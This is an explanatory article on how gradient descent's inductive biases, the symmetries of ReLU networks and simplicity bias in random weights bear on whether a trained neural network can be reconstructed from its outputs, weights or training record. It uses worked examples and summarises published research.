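# Inductive biases of gradient descent and the recoverability of trained neural networks

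## What does it mean to recover a trained network?

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, its weights (or parameters). It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers made of simple units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with one further adjustable number, its bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the sum. In a ReLU network the rule is max(0, z), so negative sums become zero and positive sums pass through unchanged. Large networks have billions of weights, but two neurons are enough to show most of what matters for recovery. Take a network with a single input x:

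$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\,2x-2) \;-\; 4\max(0,\,x-3)$$

The network has six weights, counting the biases, because each of its two neurons has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight. Both neurons output zero below x = 1. Only one is active between 1 and 3, where f has slope 6. Both are active beyond 3, where the slope drops to 2. The function is piecewise linear, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on.

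Training sets the weights. It needs example inputs with their desired outputs, and a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

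Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Suppose f should output 17 at x = 5 but outputs 16, and the loss is the squared error. The neuron with outgoing weight −4 has the value 2 at this input, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is 2 × (16 − 17) × 2 = −4. With a step size of 0.01, the weight moves to −3.96. This change on its own would raise the output to 16.08, but a real step moves all six weights at once. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, and the popular variant Adam also adjusts the step for each weight based on its past gradients. Methods like these, which use only gradients of the loss, are called first-order optimisation methods.

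Before training, practitioners draw the weights at random from a fixed distribution, usually one with a small spread around zero. This is called random initialisation. Starting with equal weights would not work, because two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights get the same gradient at every step and stay identical.

The data rarely settle where the steps end. Say the training examples are the three points (0, 0), (2, 6) and (5, 16). The function f fits them perfectly, and so does another two-neuron network:

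$$g(x) = 3\max(0,\,x) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{3}\max(0,\,x-2)$$

But f(1) is 0 and g(1) is 3. A training procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it end at one of these functions rather than the other. The architecture, random initialisation, optimiser and batch order can all contribute.

Recovering a trained network means that someone who did not train it reconstructs it from its answers to inputs, its weights, or a record of how it was trained. An auditor who can only query a model wants to know how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. The model's owner may want to prevent this reconstruction. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes thieves who want to avoid the cost of training, and attackers who want a private copy on which to prepare attacks against the original. Researchers trying to explain networks face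 a related difficulty when several explanations fit the same observations.

### Different weights, same function

Some weight settings are impossible to tell apart from the outside. Writing the two neurons of f in the opposite order gives a different point in weight space, the six-dimensional space of all settings, and exactly the same outputs. Rescaling a neuron does the same. Multiply the incoming weight and bias of the neuron that switches on at x = 1 by ten, and divide its outgoing weight by ten:

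$$3\max(0,\,2x-2) \;=\; 0.3\max(0,\,20x-20)$$

At x = 5, the left side is 3 × 8 and the right side is 0.3 × 80, and both equal 24. Any positive factor c works, because max(0, cz) = c max(0, z). A change to the weights that does not alter the function is called a symmetry.

A layer of d neurons has d! orderings and one free scale per neuron. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that for ReLU networks there is nothing more to find of this general kind. Reordering and positive rescaling exhaust the function-preserving maps of the whole weight space, within a broad class of regular maps that the paper calls quasianalytic. They then measured how much the symmetries shrink the set of functions. Their yardstick is the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that everything the architecture can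 compute, with weights of bounded size, lies within a distance ε of one of them. For a network with one hidden layer, S weights, H hidden neurons and G orderings, it grows like

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{-(S-H)}}{G}$$

as ε shrinks. In the two-neuron network f, six weights minus two free scales leaves four numbers, which are the positions of the two kinks and the change of slope at each.

Symmetry reduces the count only slightly for networks of ordinary size. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output has 100,609 weights, and removing the free scales lowers the exponent to 100,481. Dividing by the 128! orderings removes about 716 bits from the count, while each halving of ε adds about 100,000 bits. So symmetry does not make the set of possible networks small, and if the set of trained networks is small, training must be the reason.

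In individual networks, the weights can sometimes change in ways the general theorem doesn't cover without changing the function the network computes. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe several mechanisms for these hidden symmetries. A neuron in a second hidden layer whose incoming weights and bias are all negative is never active, because the ReLU outputs that feed it are never negative, so small changes to its weights have no effect. The weight between two neurons that are never active on the same input can also change slightly without effect. Their experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that the chance of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as depth grows, and rises towards one as width and input dimension grow together. The experiments did not address how often trained networks have hidden symmetries.

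### Grades of recovery

The exact weights of a ReLU network cannot be recovered from its outputs alone because of the symmetries. The remaining recovery goals differ considerably in strength.

Approximate recovery means producing a network that agrees with the target on most inputs from a stated distribution. For numerical outputs, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, put two tolerances into the definition. Networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if

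$$\Pr_x\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

for inputs x drawn from that set. Functional recovery asks for agreement on every input. It is a severe demand: some small networks need exponentially many queries, and even with both sets of weights in hand, checking that two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general. Weight recovery means finding the target's weights up to symmetries. It brings functional recovery with it, whereas a functionally perfect copy may still have different weights if the target has hidden symmetries.

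Approximate recovery has to be defined for a stated distribution of inputs because a copy can match its target well on one distribution and poorly on another, as an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows. They trained networks on labels supplied by a target network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and varied the starting weights and the order of the data. Agreement with the target was 93.4% on held-out test pictures, 67.1% on pictures altered to provoke mistakes, and 60.2% on uniformly random inputs. Even the 93.4% overstates how well the copying worked, since accuracy on the task was about 90% and two networks that are mostly right must mostly agree.

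### Kinds of access

How much of a network can be recovered depends on which outputs are visible. A classifier might return only its chosen label, the label with a confidence score, or scores for the top few classes or all of them. The most informative interface returns the logits, the raw scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, point out that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. Labels also leave more networks indistinguishable than logits do, because doubling every logit doesn't change the label, and neither does adding the same quantity to all of them, even if that quantity varies with the input.

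Being able to choose the inputs is a further advantage, which theorists treat separately. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), which concerns a component of language models, contrasts prediction from randomly sampled examples with exact recovery from queries that the learner chooses. The two-neuron network shows why the choice helps. Querying f at 1.5 and 2 gives the line 6x − 6, querying it at 4 and 5 gives 2x + 6, and the lines meet at x = 3, where a neuron switches on. Methods for extracting weights build on such kinks. Random inputs would include useful pairs only by chance, which becomes unlikely in a network with many inputs and neurons.

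Someone who already has the weights doesn't need to recover them, but still doesn't know what the network does across its inputs. How much of this they can deduce from the weights without running the network on samples is an open problem. Finally, someone might have a record of training that includes the data, the starting weights and the order of the batches. In principle, they could run the training again. When Jagielski and colleagues fixed both the starting weights and the batch order, the resulting networks still agreed on only 93.7% of test images. They attributed the remaining disagreement to small irregularities in how graphics processors do arithmetic.

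### Recovery as inference

Evidence about a network rules out candidates, and Bayes' rule describes the bookkeeping. For a candidate network g and the answers A collected so far,

$$P(g \mid A) \;\propto\; P_{\text{train}}(g)\; P(A \mid g).$$

The last factor is the fit. When answers are exact, the fit is 1 for a candidate that reproduces all of them and 0 for any other, so inference removes the candidates that fail and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if three functions start with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and one answer rules out the first, the other two rise to two thirds and one third.

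The factor P_train is the training prior, the probability of each network before any query, given the architecture, the initialisation, the optimiser and the source of the data. It can be defined using quantities from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). The parameter-function map takes a weight setting to the function it computes. Applying this map to random starting weights gives every function f a probability P(f) before any training. Training to zero error on a fixed data set D gives another distribution, P_OPT(f | D), the probability that the optimiser ends at f. To estimate it, Mingard and colleagues typically trained between ten thousand and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared, treating two networks as the same function if they labelled a chosen test set identically. An outsider seldom knows D and has to average P_OPT(f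 | D) over the data sets that the trainer might have used, which gives the training prior.

Mingard and colleagues also use Bayes' rule, but they take the training data as evidence and ask which function training is likely to produce. In recovery, the evidence is the behaviour of a network that already exists.

The prior determines the minimum number of answers needed to recover a network. Singling out one of N equally likely functions takes log₂ N bits. If all settings of 100,000 weights, at 32 bits each, were equally likely and computed different functions, recovery would take 3.2 million bits, and no scheme could succeed with fewer than about 960,000 ten-class labels. If training in effect picked from only 2^1000 functions, the minimum would drop to about 300 labels, and well-chosen queries might come near it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly suggests putting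 a prior over candidate explanations of a network and selecting the queries that most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

### Two families of the same size

Counting bits lets an outsider determine when there is enough evidence to single out a network, but it doesn't provide a method for finding that network. An outsider can have all the evidence needed and still be unable to find it.

Consider functions that take 128 bits as input and return one bit. In the linear family, each function has a secret string s of 128 bits. It multiplies each input bit by the matching bit of s, adds up the products and returns 1 if the total is odd. There are 2^128 such functions. Each query gives one linear equation in the bits of s. With three bits instead of 128, the answers 1, 0 and 1 to the inputs 110, 011 and 001 give s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0 and s₃ = 1 (counting 1 + 1 as 0), so s = 011. With 128 bits,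 any 128 linearly independent inputs determine s, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it in about two million elementary operations. If the inputs are chosen at random, about 130 are enough on average.

The keyed family also has 2^128 members, one for each 128-bit key of a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without the key, no efficient test based on its answers can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are coin flips. Each one-bit answer rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 140 answers, the expected number of wrong keys left is 2^−12, or roughly one in four thousand, so the right key is almost certainly the only one that fits. Checking a proposed key is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the right one. A machine trying a billion billion keys per second would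 need about ten trillion years to try them all. Approximate recovery is no easier, because an efficient method that predicted new answers noticeably better than guessing would also distinguish the function from coin flips, which the definition rules out.

The keyed family rests on the assumption that some functions are hard to reverse, which nobody has proved for any function now in use, according to *Researchers Identify 'Master Problem' Underlying All Cryptography* (Quanta Magazine, 2022). People trust a cipher because it has survived attacks so far, and attacks improve. The usual stand-in for the keyed family is AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model helped make one attack on AES-128 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack reaches only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and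 needs an impractical number of chosen inputs. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without saying which. For any particular cipher, one can therefore claim only that no efficient way to break it is known.

So the two families are equally small, and identifying a member takes about the same number of answers in either. The difference is that the linear family's answers combine into equations that an algorithm can solve. ReLU networks can compute members of both families if someone sets the weights by hand to imitate a digital circuit.

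A similar gap appears in networks that contain no cipher. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) analysed a student network that learns from the noisy outputs of a teacher network with the same architecture. The student's posterior is the prior over weights times the fit to the examples. They used statistical physics to calculate what an ideal student with this posterior would achieve when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. In networks with one hidden layer, the ideal student learns only a quadratic approximation of the teacher when data is scarce. Past a critical amount of data, its individual neurons begin to line up with the teacher's, which is the beginning of weight recovery. For some teachers, particularly those whose outgoing weights take only discrete values, the practical algorithms tested, including Adam, got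 stuck at solutions without this alignment. Barbier and colleagues argue that for many teachers, reaching it takes time exponential in the input dimension. They used random inputs and drew the teacher's weights independently at random. The results might differ for a trained teacher or a student that can choose its queries.

A version of the gap appears in ordinary training. Software usually draws the starting weights from a pseudorandom generator initialized with one short number, the seed. If the data and code are fixed, the hardware is perfectly repeatable, and a 64-bit seed also determines the batch order, training can produce at most 2^64 networks, vastly fewer than either family above. This limit is nearly useless to someone attempting recovery, because they would have to repeat the training for one seed after another, up to 2^64 times. It would help far more to know that most seeds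 lead to nearly the same function, or that the resulting networks differ in a pattern that queries can reveal.

The question is then whether the set of trained networks is small and has structure that an algorithm can use. If it is only small, trained networks might be like the keyed family, where the answers contain enough information but the search is infeasible. For the search to be feasible, gradient descent from random weights would have to produce networks with some structure that makes them easier to find, as linearity does for the 128 unknown bits.

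## Which functions do random weights favour?

Every weight setting computes some function, so if some functions occupy much more of weight space than others, random weights favour them before any training. A single neuron illustrates this. It takes two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when xa + yb + z is positive and 0 otherwise, with x, y and z drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. There are 16 functions from two bits to one, and this neuron can compute 14 of them. A commenter on the forum post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calculated some of the probabilities. The neuron returns 1 on every input with probability 13/48, computes OR with probability 2/48, and computes AND with probability 1/48. By symmetry, it returns 0 on every input with probability 13/48, so the two functions that ignore their inputs occupy more than half of weight space.

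"Simple" is only roughly the right word for the functions the weights favour here. AND and OR are about equally easy to describe, but one is twice as likely as the other.

### Seven inputs

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for the same effect in a larger network. The network takes seven bits, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each and returns one bit. It has 2,001 weights. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew ten million random weight settings from each of several Gaussian and uniform distributions, and ten billion from one, and counted how often each function came up without training the network.

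If all the functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. Instead, some came up again and again, and the frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample could reveal. The choice of distribution made little difference. The function in place r of the ranking had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}$$

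This is Zipf's law, and the formula has no adjustable numbers. It implies that the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, and the thousandth most common about once in 89,000, or more than 100,000 times in ten billion.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string, with the inputs in numerical order, and applying the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which underlies common file compression. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and starts a new "word" whenever it reaches a stretch that it can't copy from earlier in the string. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times log₂ 128 = 7. Constant strings get the minimum value of 7. The alternating string 010101… has three words (a 0, a 1, and a long remainder that repeats what came before), so its complexity is 21. All the high-probability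 functions had low complexity.

Their theoretical explanation starts from an upper bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide class of input-output maps:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. The idea behind such bounds is that someone who knows the architecture and the sampling distribution could give the most probable functions the shortest codes, so a function with probability p would need about log₂(1/p) bits. Since the architecture takes little space to describe, a probable function must have a short description. But a function with a short description may still be very rare.

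Parity, which returns 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, has low Kolmogorov complexity because it can be written in one line of code. But flipping any input bit flips the output, so parity is as complex as possible by a measure of sensitivity to input changes. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that measures of this kind also correlate with probability. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) uses a related definition, under which a function is simple if it consists mostly of terms that each involve few inputs. Parity isn't simple by this definition, because it is a single term that involves every input. Another commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* called it misleading to describe the favoured functions as having low Kolmogorov complexity, because practical measures detect only some kinds of regularity. Mingard, whose work the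 post discusses, agreed that Kolmogorov complexity wasn't the best measure.

The linear family in the previous section consists of parities, each over a secret subset of the input bits. They are easy to recover from queries, but most depend on dozens of bits and are complex by these measures. A function can therefore be easy to recover without being favoured by random weights.

### Does training follow the same odds?

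A bias in random weights matters for trained networks only if it survives training. In 2020, Mingard and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing the probability that SGD reaches a function with the probability that random weights compute it, given that they fit the training data. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 pictures to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They distinguished functions by how they classified 100 test pictures, which allows about 10^30 different functions.

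To estimate the probabilities under SGD, they counted the outcomes of a million training runs. The probabilities under random weights were harder to estimate, because drawing weights until a network fits 10,000 pictures would take far too long. They instead used the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a joint Gaussian distribution, called a Gaussian process. With squared-error loss, they could condition this distribution exactly on the training labels, and they drew a million samples from the result.

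The two methods found 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under random sampling, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method. For the most likely functions, the two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other, whereas the average function had a probability of 10^−30. The probabilities also matched, though somewhat less closely, for convolutional and recurrent networks and on datasets of clothing pictures and film reviews.

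Part of this striking agreement has a simple explanation. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test pictures were close to independent, so the probability of a function was roughly the product of the probabilities for its 100 labels. Two methods that are right about 98% of the time and tend to misclassify the same pictures will therefore agree on which functions are likely. The test also doesn't cover unusual inputs, where Jagielski and colleagues found that copies diverged from their targets despite agreeing well with them on test pictures.

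The match weakened when the data became less regular. With 20% of the training labels randomised, the shared functions still had 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under SGD, which reached many functions that were unlikely under random weights. Mingard and colleagues suggest that when one function fills a vastly larger part of weight space than another, more starting points should lead to it, whatever the details of the optimiser. Those details matter more when the difference in size is smaller.

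They called such details second-order effects. For networks trained with Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the step size reduced it to 2.14%. Adam and Adagrad, another variant of SGD, gave similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. These effects are small when explaining why networks generalise at all, but they matter more when identifying one particular network, since a training prior based on the wrong optimiser or batch size would assign the wrong probabilities to candidate networks.

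In the 2018 paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that training and random sampling agreed closely on the seven-bit problem when the assumed random weights had a large spread, but much less closely when the spread was smaller. When they measured the trained weights in their image classifiers, the variance was about ten times smaller than they had assumed. They took this as a possible sign that SGD adds a bias of its own.

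### How much depends on the architecture

None of these experiments had varied the bias to see whether training changed with it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this in a ten-layer network with seven inputs by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped curve. Drawing a tanh network's starting weights from a wider distribution weakens its preference for simple functions, whereas doing the same in a ReLU network has little effect. They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input strings and tested them on the rest. Networks with the weaker bias made many more errors than those with the stronger bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

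Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more likely than average, but this didn't offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability, as roughly happened in the strongly biased network. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions of complexity 100 are together about 65,000 times more likely than those of complexity 20.

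This also shows that random networks compute more than a few simple functions. They compute the simplest ones repeatedly, but they also compute complex ones, almost never the same one twice. If Zipf's law holds beyond the functions sampled so far, the million most likely functions of seven inputs would have only about 16% of the total probability, and half of the total would lie beyond rank 2^64. Identifying the function that a random network computes would then take about 70 bits on average, compared with 128 if all functions were equally likely.

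Other architectures have different biases. According to the summary in Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko's *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Teney and colleagues' *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that most of weight space contains functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often but not always low. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes networks whose activation functions were designed to favour complex functions. It also describes work finding that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are so strongly biased towards simple functions of a few input bits that researchers could construct noisy data sets on which they fail. An outsider who doesn't know a network's architecture therefore can't assume that it shares ReLU networks' bias towards simple functions.

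### Guessing weights until the data fit

If random weights supply most of the bias, guess and check should be able to replace gradient descent. This method draws weights at random until a network fits the training data, then keeps that network. The volume hypothesis is that networks found this way would generalise well, because good solutions fill most of the volume of weight space that fits the data. Chiang and colleagues reported supporting experiments in 2022, but Peleg and Hein then found confounding factors in them. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein's *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) showed that guess and check did worse than SGD, though with at most 32 training examples, since guessing soon becomes too slow as examples are added.

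Pakman and colleagues reached 600 examples by restricting every weight to +1 or −1 and using a method from statistical physics, the Wang–Landau algorithm. It walks through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed reveals how many weight settings have each combination. Some runs took almost four weeks. The most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training data is what guess and check would typically achieve. For the smallest of the three networks, with 75,958 weights, the results were:

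| Training examples | Digits, random weights | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random weights | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture increasingly dominates as data grows. The gap in error rate between random weights and gradient descent does shrink in percentage points, although not at every step for every network they tried. The ratio of errors fell on clothing, where random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 1.4 times as many with 600, but on digits it rose from 1.7 to 2.2. It is still unknown whether the gap would close with 60,000 examples, or with ordinary continuous weights.

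In matrix factorisation, a simpler model, the answer depends on the network's width and depth. The network is a product of weight matrices and must reconstruct a hidden low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random setting and ignoring the data, whereas gradient descent is known to generalise well in such problems. The entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave almost like independent random numbers, so measuring some of them reveals little about the others. Adding depth has the opposite effect, and guess and check eventually generalises perfectly, because a long product of random matrices is dominated by one direction, which makes it nearly rank one and so close to the kind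 of matrix sought. The result about width rules out the volume hypothesis as a general law, but it covers activations such as tanh and not ReLU, and Pakman and colleagues found that random solutions mostly improved slightly in their wider ReLU networks.

### The volume around a trained network

It is impossible to count the functions a language model can compute, but one can estimate how much of weight space behaves like a particular trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) calls this the network's local volume. It is the probability that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution land in a certain neighbourhood of the trained weights. This neighbourhood contains every point that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line before the network's behaviour changes by more than a set amount.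 The change in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of output probabilities, averaged over a sample of inputs.

A network's information content is the negative base-2 logarithm of its local volume. This is the number of bits needed to specify the neighbourhood to someone who knows only the initialisation distribution. For example, a local volume of 1/1024 gives an information content of 10 bits.

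The estimator picks random directions u and finds the distance r(u) to the edge of the neighbourhood by repeated halving. In n dimensions, the ordinary volume is

$$V = \frac{|S^{n-1}|}{n}\;\mathbb{E}_u\big[\,r(u)^n\,\big]$$

where |S^(n−1)| is the surface area of the unit sphere. For a circle this gives (2π/2)r² = πr². Because some weights have no effect at all, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank, the ordinary volume can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its probability under the initialisation distribution.

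Earlier estimates applied the formula to a modest number of random directions and came out far too small. The average is correct in principle, but when n is in the millions, nearly all of it comes from rare directions in which the neighbourhood extends unusually far, and a sample almost never includes them. Suppose a neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the others. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10. But a random direction nearly always has a substantial component along the short axes and reaches the edge at a distance of about 1.4, so the typical estimate is too small by a factor of around 10^850.

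Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by choosing flatter directions more often and correcting the average for that choice. They found these directions using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. Large overestimates are extremely unlikely with this method, so the larger of two estimates for the same network is almost certainly more accurate. Even a perfect estimate would miss regions that no straight line can reach. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) defends local measures despite this, because the full region of low loss may be infinite and contain networks with quite different test performance.

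Scherlis and Belrose estimated a local volume of one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), or about 1.2 billion bits, for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. Writing down 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes less than a billion bits. Either the estimate is still much too low, or training moved the weights to values that the initialisation distribution describes poorly. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

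Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. Local volume fell during training, as one would expect if a network accumulates information. An image classifier was also trained to do well on its training data but badly on a separate set of pictures. By the end, it had a smaller local volume than a normally trained network, so the method could detect that it generalised poorly. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes the link to information more concrete. The smaller the region of acceptable weights, the more precisely one has to store each weight to stay inside it.

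The results fit the idea that volume influences what training finds. But Scherlis and Belrose think its strongest version, in which training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false. That posterior gives each weight setting a probability proportional to its initial probability times e^(−L), where L is the loss. Gradient descent with the right kind of added noise would sample from it, but only after an unrealistically long time.

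Gradient descent also differs from posterior sampling on small scales. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, it shrinks the distance from the bottom by a factor e^(−ht) after time t. If many networks start equally spread out in two directions, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 10, then at t = 1 they are about 8,000 times more spread out in the flatter direction. With a broad prior, the posterior would be only about three times wider in that direction. The noise in SGD doesn't correct this, because it is stronger in steep directions. Scherlis and Belrose prefer a weaker hypothesis, that training ends in each separate low-loss region with probability roughly proportional to the region's initial probability, but doesn't sample correctly within it. Nobody has yet tested this directly on a large network.

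### From likely functions to a search

A bias towards simple functions shortens the description of the likely candidates, but it doesn't give someone attempting recovery a way to find the target among them. Guess and check needs on average 1/p attempts to hit a region of probability p, which is hopeless for anything like the Pythia figure. Trying functions in order of probability is no better. Even for the random seven-input network, Zipf's law implies a 50% chance of having to try more than 2^64 candidates. Querying all 128 possible inputs would reveal the whole function, but this works because the table of outputs is tiny, not because of the bias.

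A function with a short description can also be hard to find. Each function in the keyed family from the previous section is hard to find, even though a fixed program and a 128-bit key fully describe it. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect that networks won't reproduce the outputs of a good pseudorandom generator. If they are right, random weights should rarely produce such functions. That would make one kind of hard target rare, but it wouldn't provide an algorithm for finding the rest.

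Local volume also describes a network's probability under random weights. That probability can be astronomically small even if training reaches the network nearly every time. The training prior also depends on where the gradient steps lead. Mingard and colleagues, who make the strongest case for a bias that exists before training, expect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

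## How does gradient descent choose among networks that fit the data?

Least-squares regression with a linear model is simple enough to solve by hand. Take a model with two weights and output w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and train it on a single example, x = (1, 2) with desired output y = 5. Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example perfectly. With the loss ½(w·x − 5)², the gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = (w\cdot x - 5)\,x$$

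Each step is a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights can only move along that direction. They end at (1, 2) if they start at (0, 0), and at (3, 1) if they start at (2, −1), where the output is also 0.

In both cases training reaches the solution nearest the start, because the weights move at right angles to the line of solutions. The start (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), so training keeps all of it and adds (1, 2). The part of the start that remains also affects the function. On the new input (2, −1), the model that started at zero outputs 0 and the other outputs 5.

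The argument works for any n examples and p weights with n smaller than p. If the rows of a matrix X are the inputs, and these are linearly independent, gradient descent with small enough steps ends at

$$w_\infty = w_0 + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}(y - Xw_0)$$

Training adds a linear combination of the n training inputs to the starting weights, so the final weights lie in an n-dimensional slice of the p-dimensional weight space. With a thousand examples and a million weights, someone who knew the starting weights and the training inputs would have only a thousand numbers left to find. Without the starting weights, they would also have to find the random starting values along the 999,000 directions in which training never moved the weights.

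### Classification and the margin

Finite weights can reach the lowest squared error, but the usual classification losses have no such minimum. For example, if the input (1, 2) has the label +1 and the loss is e^(−w·x), scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further once the output has the right sign. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction converges. Weights that start at (2, −1) move along (2, −1) + c(1, 2), where c grows without limit, so their direction approaches that of (1, 2) as the starting weights become negligible in comparison.

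The ratio of the second weight to the first approaches 2, but very slowly. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, c equals ln(1 + 5t)/5 at time t. At t = 1,000,000 the weights are still almost equal, at about (5.1, 5.2).

With several examples, the weights approach the direction with the largest margin. For labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the margin is the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) when w has length 1. The examples with the smallest values have by far the largest losses, so they come to dominate the gradient. Soudry and colleagues proved this convergence for linear classifiers in 2018.

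Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers, so doubling every weight of a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight. The theorem also requires a loss with an exponential tail and a network that at some point classifies all its training data correctly. For ReLU networks it covers only gradient flow. Under these conditions, any direction that the weights θ approach is the direction of a stationary point of the problem

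$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

Minimising the length of θ while holding every example at 1 or above is equivalent to maximising the margin. A stationary point here is one that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, state for a general norm. For the ordinary length they require numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

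$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta), \qquad \lambda_i\,\big(y_i f(x_i;\theta) - 1\big) = 0$$

together with the constraints themselves. The first equation makes the weights a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example. The second allows a non-zero λᵢ only for examples exactly at the margin. For the single example above, λ = 0.2 and θ = (0.2, 0.4). These equations tie the weights to the data closely enough that researchers have used them to reconstruct training examples.

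In a linear classifier, only one direction satisfies the conditions, so the data determine every label the classifier will eventually give. In a deeper network, many directions can satisfy them, and which one training finds can depend on the initial weights. Lyu and Li point out that gradient descent can easily end at a direction whose margin isn't the largest possible. So for deep networks, the theorem constrains the final direction but doesn't determine the weights or the function.

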